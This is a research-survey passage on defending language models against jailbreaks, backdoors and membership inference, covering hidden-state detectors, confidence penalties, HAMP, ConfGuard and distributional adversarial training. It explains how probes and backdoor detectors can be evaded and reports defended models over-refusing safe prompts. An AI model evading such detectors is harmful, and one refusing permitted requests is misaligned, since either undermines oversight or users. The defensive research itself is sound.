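Sceptics reply that many internal states can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever two hidden values add up to more than 4, and a detector flags any state in which the first value exceeds 2. The states (3, 2) and (1, 4) both lead to the harmful answer, but the detector flags only (3, 2). With 4,096 dimensions, an attacker has many more ways to avoid detection, because a linear probe on one layer measures a single direction and leaves the other 4,095 free. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in a detector called SaP, which surrounds the safe hidden states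 with flat boundaries. It caught none of the adapted attacks on either model, which they attribute to the freedom that remained inside the boundaries. Bailey and colleagues reported at the 2026 ICLR conference that attackers can evade known probes, that some designs resist better than others, and that evasion reduces a model's performance on a hard task.

Zhang and colleagues present MTK as avoiding the dispute because it uses neighbours and trajectories instead of fixed distances. But MTK computes those trajectories from the same hidden states, and it still works only if jailbreaks and ordinary prompts have different trajectories. Zhang and colleagues accept that a future attack might keep a prompt among harmless neighbours at every layer and still get a harmful answer.

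The two sides disagree mainly about whether a detector can measure the same thing that the behaviour depends on. In the example with two values, a detector that measures their sum can't be evaded, because any state that does not trigger it no longer produces the harmful answer. A direct test would be to erase whatever a detector measures from the hidden states, much as Yu and colleagues erased the refusal feature, and see whether the model can still do the harmful task. If it can, the detector measures something that only accompanies the behaviour, and an attacker can in principle learn to produce the behaviour without it.

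Even if an attack need not leave a trace in the model's internal representations, avoiding one may make the attack less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured a related effect for jailbreaks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 per cent under one of these attacks and 49 per cent under another. The difference between the two attacks matters as much as the drop, since an attacker will choose the disguise that reduces accuracy less and look for one that reduces it less still.

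Repeated rounds of attack and retraining would test whether attackers can keep evading a detector that reads hidden states. After each round, the developer would retrain the detector on the states that had escaped it, and the attackers would try again. If they kept evading it just as easily, with no loss of the model's ability, the sceptics would be right in practice. If the model became worse at the harmful task with every round, detection would be worth having even if attacks were not guaranteed to leave a trace. The task would have to be hard, because a model that recites a memorised answer may need to carry very little information from layer to layer, and a small amount is easier to hide.

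## The case for acting on the model's confidence

A model's output probabilities are easier to work with than its hidden states, where a detector has to pick out an attack from thousands of numbers whose meaning differs from one model to the next. Output probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, give this natural scale as a reason to regularise outputs instead of weights or activations. A limit of 0.90 on a model's confidence has a plain meaning, unlike a bound on a perturbation to a hidden state.

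The security argument is that several attacks depend on overconfidence. Membership inference works because a network's predictions are usually more confident on its training records than on new ones. A backdoored language model may have been trained on the attacker's chosen text thousands of times, and it reproduces that text with near certainty. Attackers who alter an input word by word often use the model's probabilities to decide which changes to keep. A defence that targets overconfidence would not have to be designed for each of these attacks separately. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a model need not assign higher probabilities to its words when it answers a forbidden question than when it answers an ordinary one.

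Some developers train the model to be less confident. Others leave the model unchanged and either alter the confidence scores that users see or monitor them for patterns that ordinary text rarely produces.

### Rewarding uncertainty during training

Ordinary training uses hard labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The loss, −ln *p*, keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training goes on raising the model's confidence long after the model has got the example right. Pereyra and colleagues counter this with a confidence penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

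$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta\, H\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

The developer chooses the strength, β. The effect on each score follows from the gradient of the entropy:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(-\log p_i - H)$$

In the ferry example, where the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the gradient is −0.26 for "noon" and 0.13 for each of the other words, so the penalty lowers the score for "noon" and raises the other two.

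Training on hard labels alone keeps pushing the model's confidence in the right answer towards 1. Adding a confidence penalty, weighted by β, stops this at a lower value. With three classes and a β of 1, the loss is lowest when the right answer has a probability of about 0.68. A weak penalty has much less effect, and with ten classes and a β of 0.1 that probability is 0.9996. Pereyra and colleagues got their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a β of 0.1, so a penalty tuned for accuracy may leave training records easy to recognise.

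They also describe a version that penalises confidence only when the entropy falls below a threshold Γ, by adding β max(0, Γ − *H*) to the loss. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward confidence.) With the threshold, the model can learn quickly at first, and the penalty takes effect as its predictions become more confident.

Label smoothing, a close relative of the confidence penalty, takes a little probability from the correct label and spreads it over the rest. Pereyra and colleagues show that the confidence penalty uses the KL divergence of the prediction from a uniform distribution, while label smoothing uses the reverse divergence. For a prediction of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), these are 1.08 and 3.51 nats. The first cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10, but the second grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so label smoothing penalises a model more heavily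 for ruling out a class.

Neither method had to reduce accuracy, unlike Granziol's gradient penalty. On CIFAR-10, the confidence penalty lowered the error rate from 7.04 to 6.77 per cent. On a standard collection of news text, it lowered a language model's perplexity from 78.4 to 74.7, compared with 76.6 for label smoothing. In translation, the benefit almost disappeared when the model also used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pereyra and colleagues were trying to improve predictions on new data and did not test their models against attacks.

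### HAMP

Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, apply the same idea to membership inference. Known attacks use many measures, including the loss, the entropy and how far an input must change before the predicted label changes. Chen and Pattabiraman argue that all of these indirectly measure overconfidence. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, an ordinary network's average confidence was more than 25 points higher on training records than on new ones.

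Their defence, HAMP, replaces each hard label with a soft label whose entropy is at least a fraction γ of the maximum. For *k* classes,

$$H(y') \ge \gamma \ln k, \qquad y'_j = \begin{cases} p & \text{for the correct class} \\ (1-p)/(k-1) & \text{for every other class} \end{cases}$$

With three classes and a γ of 0.9, the label must have an entropy of at least 0.9 × 1.10, or 0.989 nats. The label (0.56, 0.22, 0.22) has an entropy of 0.991, so it just qualifies. The KL divergence of this label from a prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) is 0.39 nats, and it rises to 1.35 if the prediction sharpens to (0.99, 0.005, 0.005). With a hard label, the same sharpening would reduce the loss from 0.11 to 0.01.

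The full training objective combines the soft labels with an entropy term like the one in the confidence penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y' \,\|\, F_\theta(x)\big) - \alpha\, H\big(F_\theta(x)\big)$$

*F* is the network's prediction. The soft label draws the prediction towards one particular distribution, while the entropy term rewards any prediction that spreads probability widely. Chen and Pattabiraman try many values of γ and α and keep a pair that gives high accuracy on held-out data and a small gap between that and training accuracy.

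The resulting networks make predictions with very low confidence. On Purchase100, average entropy rose from 0.389 to 4.485 nats for training records and from 0.576 to 4.490 for new ones, close to the maximum of 4.605 for 100 classes. A prediction with an entropy of 4.485 might give 9 per cent to one class and just under 1 per cent to each of the other 99. A classifier with such low confidence can still be accurate, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. But a language model that draws its next token at random from such a distribution would usually pick the wrong one.

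HAMP also changes the scores when someone queries the network. It runs the network on a random input, which usually produces an uncertain prediction, and reorders those scores to match the real prediction's ranking of the classes. If the real scores are (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and the random ones are (0.25, 0.45, 0.30), the user sees (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). The ranking stays the same, but the scores no longer show how sure the network was, so a hospital could not rely on them to decide which diagnoses a doctor should check.

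Chen and Pattabiraman tested combinations of HAMP's parts on Purchase100. They measured the share of training records that the best attack could identify while wrongly naming 1 in 1,000 records from outside the training set. Random guessing would identify 0.1 per cent.

| Parts of HAMP in use | Accuracy on new records (%) | Training records identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.85 | 14.37 |
| Score replacement | 80.85 | 8.51 |
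| Soft labels | 81.75 | 4.76 |
| Entropy term | 81.10 | 3.39 |
| Soft labels and entropy term | 81.15 | 1.86 |
| All three | 81.15 | 0.40 |

Across five datasets, the full HAMP defence reduced the average share from 13.48 to 0.8 per cent and lost 0.46 points of accuracy. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the model, did better on privacy, with a share of 0.36 per cent. But it lost 23.8 points of accuracy on the three datasets where Chen and Pattabiraman used it. Unlike differential privacy, HAMP comes with no proof of privacy.

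Label smoothing shows that the amount of softening matters. Chen and Pattabiraman set its strength to maximise accuracy and gained 2.4 points on average, but attackers still identified 5.1 per cent of training records. On a set of hospital records, label smoothing increased the share identified from 3.87 to 5.61 per cent. HAMP's labels had between 4 and 50 times as much entropy as those from label smoothing.

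### What hidden scores leave in place

Replacing the scores without retraining still let attackers identify 8.51 per cent of training records, well over half the original share. MemGuard, an earlier defence that adds noise to the scores but never changes the predicted label, cut the average share identified from 13.48 to 6.7 per cent. Both defences change only what a user sees, and the network still responds differently to its training records than to other records.

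One sign of this is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's prediction would change. On CIFAR-100, this distance averaged 0.342 for training images and 0.226 for new ones. Hiding the scores doesn't alter these distances. HAMP's training brought the averages closer together, to 0.289 and 0.234.

Even accuracy reveals something about membership. The ordinary Purchase100 network classified 99.4 per cent of training records correctly but only 80.9 per cent of new ones. Given equal numbers of each, someone who guessed that the correctly classified records came from the training data and the rest did not would be right 59 per cent of the time, without seeing a score. After HAMP's training, the figure is 55 per cent. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) found that predicted labels alone could reveal membership about as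 well as full scores. It also found that, of the defences then available, only differential privacy and strong L2 regularisation, which keeps a network's weights small, meaningfully reduced the leak.

Chen and Pattabiraman included label-only attacks in their tests of HAMP, a later defence, and assumed that attackers knew the defence and half of the training records. For one attack, they trained 128 comparison networks with the same soft labels, entropy term and score replacement as the target. In another test, the attacker had also poisoned the training data to make particular records easier to recognise, a combined threat that Wang and Luan warn about. The attacker identified 52.4 per cent of those records in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.34 per cent in one with HAMP. These are good results against informed attackers, although all the models were classifiers with 10 to 100 classes.

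### Confidence and altered text

If attackers use a model's probabilities to find damaging changes to a text, making those probabilities less extreme could strengthen or weaken the model's defence. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared several kinds of training on text classifiers. One method divides a network's scores by a temperature, *T*, before the softmax. With scores of 2.89, 0 and 0, raising *T* from 1 to 10 lowers the top probability from 0.90 to 0.40.

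Wang and Lin tested this with *T* fixed at 10 and also proposed a version in which the temperature depends on the prediction's entropy:

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + a\,H(p)$$

Here *T*<sub>base</sub> is 10 and *a* is 0.5. (One passage in the paper says that uncertainty should lower the temperature, but in the formula and a later passage it raises it.) With two classes, the entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, so the temperature varies only between 10 and 10.35. Most of any benefit must therefore come from the high base temperature.

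The table gives results for RoBERTa, a widely used text classifier, on short film reviews. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, and TextBugger also misspells them. PGD, like FreeLB, is adversarial training on word embeddings.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, TextFooler (%) | Accuracy, TextBugger (%) | Training time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 7.8 | 31.5 | 1.0 |
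| PGD | 94.3 | 8.8 | 34.2 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.1 | 6.4 | 36.9 | 2.6 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3 | 11.6 | 44.8 | 1.1 |
| Temperature of 10 | 94.7 | 45.6 | 56.8 | 1.1 |
| Temperature with entropy term | 94.8 | 48.9 | 59.9 | 1.1 |

The temperature methods were far more robust than adversarial training and took much less time. The gains varied widely between tasks. With the entropy term, RoBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 6.1 to 50.4 per cent when judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, but only from 58.0 to 63.0 per cent on questions about everyday social situations.

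The gain on film reviews is large enough to warrant caution as well as interest. Wang and Lin cite a warning by Raina and colleagues about an "illusion of robustness". When a network is extremely confident, changing a word hardly moves its probabilities, so an attacker who relies on them can't tell which changes bring the attack closer to success. The network may look robust even though the damaging changes still exist. Score masking has the same weakness, since it hides information from the attacker without changing the network's decisions.

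Wang and Lin believe that training at a high temperature corrects this problem by softening predictions, but that depends on the temperature when the model is in use. To reach a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 10, the network in the three-class example must learn a top score of 28.9. If it then ran at a temperature of 1, its confidence would be within a trillionth of 1. Training would have sharpened the network's visible predictions, and some of the apparent robustness could be the illusion that Raina and colleagues describe. Wang and Lin ran both attacks with their default settings, so the results don't rule this out. Repeating the tests with an attacker who rescales the scores first would help settle this.

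### Watching for a run of near-certainty

A backdoor in a language model often makes it produce a fixed piece of text, such as a link or a command. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) detects this from the model's confidence as it writes. Its reasoning starts with how often the fixed text appears in training. If 10 per cent of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, the attacker's text appears 3,000 times over three passes through the data, while each clean example appears three times.

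A model trained this way produces the attacker's text with very high confidence at every token, a pattern that Wang and colleagues call sequence lock. Ordinary writing, unlike a planted command, has branch points, where several continuations are reasonable and the top probability drops. After "The ferry leaves at", for example, a model might spread its probability over several times of day.

ConfGuard keeps a count of consecutive tokens whose top probability exceeds a threshold *P*:

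$$c_t = \begin{cases} c_{t-1} + 1 & \text{if } \max_w p_t(w) > P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

ConfGuard stops the model and raises an alarm when more than *L* tokens in a row each have a probability above *P*. Wang and colleagues set *P* to 0.99 and *L* to 10, so the eleventh such token in a row triggers the alarm. They also tried a rule based on the joint probability of the tokens in the window, which gave more false alarms. A joint rule can miss a single token that the model was less sure of. If nine tokens have probabilities close to 1 and one has 0.92, their joint probability is still above 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, but the 0.92 token resets ConfGuard's count.

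The method needs only the probability of each chosen token, which many commercial services provide, so a customer who doesn't trust a model's supplier can use it. It added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds. Wang and colleagues tested it on three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, with triggers ranging from rare words to a Shakespearean style. The table gives average detection and false-alarm rates, in per cent, when the planted text was a command to run a malicious script. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests, and UltraChat is a collection of conversations.

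| Model | SIQA: detected / false alarms | UltraChat: detected / false alarms | CommonsenseQA: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |
| Llama | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| Qwen | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |

Half the inputs in the test sets contained triggers, but triggers would be much rarer in normal use. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a trigger and ConfGuard wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 500 false alarms for each real trigger.

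### Predictable text and careful attackers

Models are also near-certain when they write standard phrases, copy a quotation or answer in a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained the models to answer multiple-choice tests with "The answer is" and the chosen option, and false alarms were worst on these tests. With a different planted text and a rare-word trigger, ConfGuard flagged 60 per cent of Qwen's clean answers on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already seen that test, or something like it, in training.

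A modest rise in predictability can cause many more alarms. Suppose that each token in a 50-token reply has a 50 per cent chance of having a confidence above 0.99, independently of the others. About 1 per cent of replies would then contain 11 such tokens in a row, compared with about 23 per cent if the chance were 70 per cent. Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms, but the best run length was about 14 tokens on SIQA and UltraChat and about 9 on CommonsenseQA, so no one setting suits every use.

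Training a model on a text isn't enough to cause the pattern. When Wang and colleagues ran ConfGuard on conversations from Llama's training set, it flagged about 5.1 per cent of them, compared with 5.3 per cent of new conversations. Memorised records and planted text may both make a model overconfident, but to very different degrees, so a threshold that detects one can miss the other.

A defender could instead check whether a model is more confident about a particular text than it should be. One of the membership attacks that Chen and Pattabiraman tested does this by comparing networks that trained on a record with networks that did not. Cleangen, an earlier backdoor defence, compares the model's probabilities with those of a second model. In Wang and colleagues' tests with the malicious command, it flagged 2.4 per cent of clean outputs on UltraChat, fewer than ConfGuard, but detected only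 71 per cent of backdoored outputs. On CommonsenseQA, it flagged 54 per cent of clean outputs. The comparison depends on the quality of the second model, which also has to be free of the backdoor.

The more serious objection to ConfGuard is that an attacker can design a backdoor that keeps the model's confidence ordinary. Wang and colleagues varied the trigger, the planted text and the share of poisoned data, but did not test such a backdoor. On CommonsenseQA, the detection rate rose gradually with the share of poisoned examples and came close to 100 per cent only when about 15 per cent were poisoned. Wang and colleagues counted an output as backdoored only if it contained the whole planted text, so at lower shares ConfGuard missed some outputs in which the backdoor had worked. All the planted texts were also fixed strings. The backdoors that Sheshadri and colleagues studied made a model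 answer harmful requests without repeating a fixed string, so they would not produce sequence lock.

Lower confidence can make a backdoor less reliable. If a model draws each token at random from its probabilities, it reproduces a 20-token text 82 per cent of the time when each token has a probability of 0.99, but only 12 per cent of the time when each has a probability of 0.90. This protection is lost if the system always picks the most likely token, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests. A single uncertain token also resets ConfGuard's count, so an attacker may be able to evade it without losing much reliability.

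This objection applies less to defences that shape confidence during training. In membership inference, the developer trains the model, and an attacker who only queries it can't choose how confident it is. The attacker has to find some remaining difference between training records and new ones, and HAMP's training reduces that difference. But HAMP's score replacement would hinder a customer who wanted to run ConfGuard, because the replaced scores would rarely show the near-certainty that ConfGuard detects. The supplier could still run ConfGuard on the original scores, but this would be of little use to a customer who suspects the supplier.

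## The case for covering the distribution of prompts

After adversarial training, a language model may refuse a request padded with an optimised string of tokens, yet answer the same request in the past tense or in a less common language. Such rewordings are ordinary language that the training data left out, so they don't have to be tuned to a particular model. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that these failures persist because training covers too little of natural language. On this view, moving the perturbation from the embeddings to a hidden layer won't help much, since training still starts from the same few prompts.

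### Population risk and empirical risk

The formula that Mądry and colleagues gave for adversarial training averages the worst-case loss over the whole data distribution. Hu and colleagues call this average the population robust risk:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Here *q* is the distribution of prompts *x* and responses *y* in natural language, and ℓ<sub>rob</sub> is that worst-case loss. Developers cannot average over all language, so they minimise the empirical robust risk, which is the same average over a finite dataset.

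This can go wrong if the search for the worst perturbation misses it, or if the dataset poorly represents what people write. Hu and colleagues think researchers have worked hard on the search and neglected the dataset.

Suppose that, of every 100 exchanges ending in a particular harmful answer, 60 begin with a direct request, 30 with a request for a story and 10 with a question about the past. A developer trains only on direct requests, and the resulting model has a worst-case loss of 0.1 on those and 4 on the others. The empirical risk is 0.1, but the population risk is 1.66. A better search around the direct requests could lower the loss on them without changing the loss on the other prompts.

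Hu and colleagues expect the gap to be wide for language models. Open-ended language is too varied for a small dataset to cover, and earlier research found that robust learning requires many examples.

### Safe output under any prompt

Hu and colleagues set a goal for language models that they call output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content, whatever prompt it receives. This differs from the goal for an image classifier, which should give a slightly altered photograph the same label as the original. With output safety, a developer doesn't have to decide whether a jailbreak still means the same as an original request, because the prompt matters only for the response it triggers.

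This goal also determines which prompts to train on. If *h*(*y*) = 1 marks a harmful response, the relevant distribution is

$$\tilde{q}(x,y) = q\big(x,y \mid h(y)=1\big)$$

To sample from it, one draws a harmful response *y* and then a prompt *x* from *q*(*x* | *y*), the distribution of prompts that lead to that response. In the example, this would give direct requests, stories and questions about the past in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10. Training would therefore concentrate on common ways of getting a harmful response.

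The population risk is an average, so it is a poor measure of safety "under any prompt". A kind of prompt that accounts for one in 10,000 harmful exchanges barely changes the average, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if it is likely to precede a harmful response in natural language. Since developers train their models on much of the same text, such a prompt should work on many models. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model and is unlikely to work on others. Hu and colleagues class most existing attacks as model-specific, including GCG and Best-of-N, which tries many randomly scrambled copies of a request.

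The evidence comes from attacks developed on Llama-3-8B and tried on five other models, two of which had their own defences. Prompts from a diffusion language model transferred much better than those from GCG or Best-of-N. They were also more varied, with an average similarity to one another of 0.178, the lowest of the three methods.

### How DAT works

A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can take a response and generate prompts that might have led to it. An ordinary language model predicts a response from a prompt and has no direct way to work backwards. Distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses prompts generated by a diffusion model to widen the training data.

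DAT starts from harmful behaviours with known harmful responses, which Hu and colleagues took from the training part of HarmBench. For each behaviour, they had the diffusion model LLaDA-8B generate 1,000 prompts for the fixed response. They tried every prompt on the model they wanted to protect, had an automatic judge score its answers for harmfulness, and kept the 16 highest-scoring prompts for each behaviour, 1,600 in all.

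The prompts then go through continuous adversarial training, the embedding method of Xhonneux and colleagues. The full objective is

$$L_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

where *L*<sub>adv</sub>, as in continuous training, is the log-probability of the harmful response minus that of a refusal. If a perturbed prompt gives the harmful response a probability of 0.20 and the refusal 0.05, the loss is 1.39. An update that changed these to 0.01 and 0.50 would lower it to −3.91.

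The last term, *L*<sub>KL</sub>, limits changes to the model's ordinary answers with the same kind of KL penalty that Sheshadri and colleagues used on Llama 3, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Hu and colleagues put practically no limit on the size of the perturbation, but they limited the search to 20 steps for one model and 40 for the other. This makes their distinction between a poor search and a poor sample less clear. Without a size limit, the embeddings of one prompt could in principle move to those of any other prompt with the same number of tokens, including many rewordings. But 20 steps of gradient descent will not find most of them. DAT may therefore work partly by giving the search better starting points.

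### What the bound asks for

Since DAT trains on generated prompts, its value depends on how closely they resemble real ones. Let *R*<sub>diff</sub> be the robust risk when the harmful responses come from the real distribution but the prompts come from the diffusion model. If the loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

In this formula, ε is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts for a harmful response, averaged over responses. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If 10 per cent of real prompts are in the past tense and none of the generated ones are, the distance is at least 0.1.

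With *M* = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two risks can differ by at most 1. They would differ by that much if the diffusion model shifted a tenth of the probability from prompts with a loss of 5 to prompts with a loss of −5, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. A developer who measured a risk of 0.5 on generated prompts would therefore know that the population risk was at most 1.5. The proof applies this reasoning to each harmful response and averages the results.

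The assumption that ε is small, which Hu and colleagues call conditional fidelity, is very hard to meet. Measuring ε would require knowing how likely every possible prompt is in real language, which nobody knows. A diffusion model that wrote fluent English prompts but left out a language used in 30 per cent of real prompts would have an ε of at least 0.3, and the bound would rise to 3. The limit *M* is uncertain too. A developer could enforce one by clipping the loss, but Hu and colleagues removed the loss thresholds from their training because the models became more robust without them.

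The filter causes a bigger problem, because the bound applies to everything the diffusion model generates, while DAT trains on the top 16 prompts out of every 1,000. If these represent the top 1.6 per cent of the generated distribution, their total variation distance from the whole of it is 0.984. Even with a perfect diffusion model, the bound for the filtered prompts would then be 9.84, and losses between −5 and 5 can differ by at most 10 anyway. The theorem supports sampling prompts from a good generator, but it provides almost no information about the risk DAT minimises in practice.

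It also gives no assurance about ordinary conversations. The main text defines population risk over all language, but the proof uses only exchanges with harmful responses.

### Results on two models

Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with DAT and tested them on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. They ran GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, submitted each plain request 1,000 times, and tried 1,024 prompts from the diffusion model. An attack counted as successful on a behaviour if any of its attempts succeeded.

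The closest competitor to DAT is *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025), which trains on both perturbed embeddings and real adversarial text. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. "Any attack" is the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded. XSTest measures excessive refusal, and a higher score means the model complied more often.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
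|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Continuous training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 | 63.6 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

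DAT cut the overall success rate to 36 per cent, less than half the rate for MixAT. On Qwen, the rate was 18 per cent for DAT, 75 per cent for MixAT and 93 per cent for continuous training. Hu and colleagues did not test LAT or circuit breakers on Qwen.

However, almost all of DAT's advantage is on the diffusion prompts, which come from the same method that generated its training prompts. Without that column, the table implies that some attack would have succeeded on between 8 and 18 of the 100 behaviours for DAT and between 4 and 10 for MixAT. On Qwen, the ranges are 5 to 8 for DAT and 5 to 7 for MixAT. DAT fixed a serious weakness that the other defences had left, but it did no better than MixAT on attacks that favoured neither method in any obvious way. Hu and colleagues also did not test past-tense or translated prompts, although failures on such prompts motivated the work.

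On Llama, DAT left the knowledge score unchanged but lowered compliance on XSTest by about 20 points, as continuous training did. Circuit breakers kept compliance high, but their training data included XSTest. DAT's losses were larger on Qwen. Compliance fell from 74.8 to 46.4 per cent with DAT and to 54.4 per cent with continuous training, and DAT lowered the score on an easy science test from 86.2 to 81.6. The Qwen comparison slightly favours DAT, because its perturbation search ran for 40 steps and continuous training's ran for 20.

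A developer can trade some robustness for compliance by changing the strength of the KL term or the number of search steps. Across these settings on Llama, DAT balanced compliance and resistance to diffusion prompts better than continuous training or MixAT did. When Hu and colleagues tuned DAT to comply nearly as often as the original model, it was about as robust as the older methods.

They also varied the number of generated prompts. The diffusion attack succeeded on 54 per cent of behaviours with one prompt per behaviour, and on 22 per cent with 16. This drop is consistent with the coverage argument, but the test prompts came from the same generator, so it may only show that the model had learned that generator's output more thoroughly. The 22 per cent is also 10 points below the 32 per cent in the main comparison, which suggests that the result can vary that much with the training run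 or settings.

The quality of the prompts mattered as much as the quantity. At equal compliance, a model trained on the 16 best prompts per behaviour resisted the diffusion attack 78 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for one trained on the 16 worst. Even a model trained on a single good prompt did better than the latter, at 46 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must be data-specific. But they chose the best prompts by their effect on the target model, so the experiment can't show whether those prompts would work on other models too.

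### Reweighting the prompts a developer has

Another response to an unrepresentative dataset is to reweight the existing prompts instead of generating text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) presents WARDEN, which gives more weight to the prompts on which the model does worst. It minimises the highest average loss over all reweightings within a set KL divergence of equal weights. This amounts to weighting the examples by a softmax of their losses at a temperature τ. For losses of 1, 1 and 4, a τ of 10 gives the third example 40 per cent of the weight, and a τ of 1 gives it 91 per cent. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

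Adding WARDEN to CAPO, the variant of continuous training that needs no ordinary conversations, cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent. One version reduced the rate to zero on Llama-3-8B, but the resulting model answered only 65 per cent of simple harmless requests. These tests used just 40 harmful requests. Reweighting takes little extra compute and evidently makes better use of a dataset, but it can't help with a kind of prompt that the dataset lacks.

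*CHASE* (2026) instead trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning to discover new attack prompts, and trains the defender on them. The defender resisted a broader range of attacks than one trained on fixed templates, but it also refused more than 70 per cent of safe prompts that involved figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters or games. Training on a wider range of attacks can evidently teach a model to reject whole styles of writing, because attackers and honest users both use them.

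*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, gives the coverage argument some indirect support. It trained two older models directly on HarmBench to test whether newer models were robust because they had already seen the benchmark. The older models improved but stayed well behind the newest ones. The survey attributes most of the difference to better data, more stages of safety training and red-teaming, although the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

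### Aligning altered text with ordinary text

Before DAT, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, had used distributions in a different way. They worked on text classifiers and found that sentences altered by word substitution formed their own clusters in the final hidden representations. A classifier that had learned only from the original clusters then mislabelled the new ones. SemRoDe trains the model to bring the two distributions together, using

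$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}, \qquad \mathrm{MMD} = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(h)] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi(\hat{h})]\,\big\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the hidden states of original texts, *h*, with those of altered texts, *ĥ*, after a function φ maps both into a larger space. The mapping reveals differences that comparing plain averages would miss. For example, if the original states are −1 and 1 and the altered ones are both 0, the averages are equal, but the discrepancy with a standard Gaussian kernel is 0.35.

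Formento and colleagues altered 10 per cent of the training texts with one attack, then tested the trained models against four attacks, each drawing its substitute words from a different source. The table shows accuracy (%) under the TextFooler attack for models trained on TextFooler's substitutions.

| Dataset | BERT, ordinary | BERT, SemRoDe | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
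| Film reviews (MR) | 13.8 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 54.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 11.4 | 40.2 | 14.2 | 46.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 30.4 | 69.4 | 32.2 | 61.2 |

Accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than one percentage point in every case. The protection usually worked against the other attacks too. On the first set of reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextBugger rose from 5.8 to 28.6 per cent, while the best competing method reached 11.0. But the choice of training attack could matter a lot. On AG News, BERT trained on substitutions from the PWWS attack was 45.0 per cent accurate under that same attack, compared with 56.2 per cent for a model with no defence.

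Formento and colleagues also tested SemRoDe against attacks that search for substitutions in other ways. It still helped, but a more exhaustive greedy search lowered BERT's accuracy to 27.4 per cent. They suggest training on a wider variety of altered texts, and Hu and colleagues later made a similar argument for prompts.

SemRoDe is a label-invariance method because it assumes that an altered review should keep its original label. But it matches the two distributions without regard to class, so training could move an altered negative review towards the positive ones. Formento and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to models that generate text.

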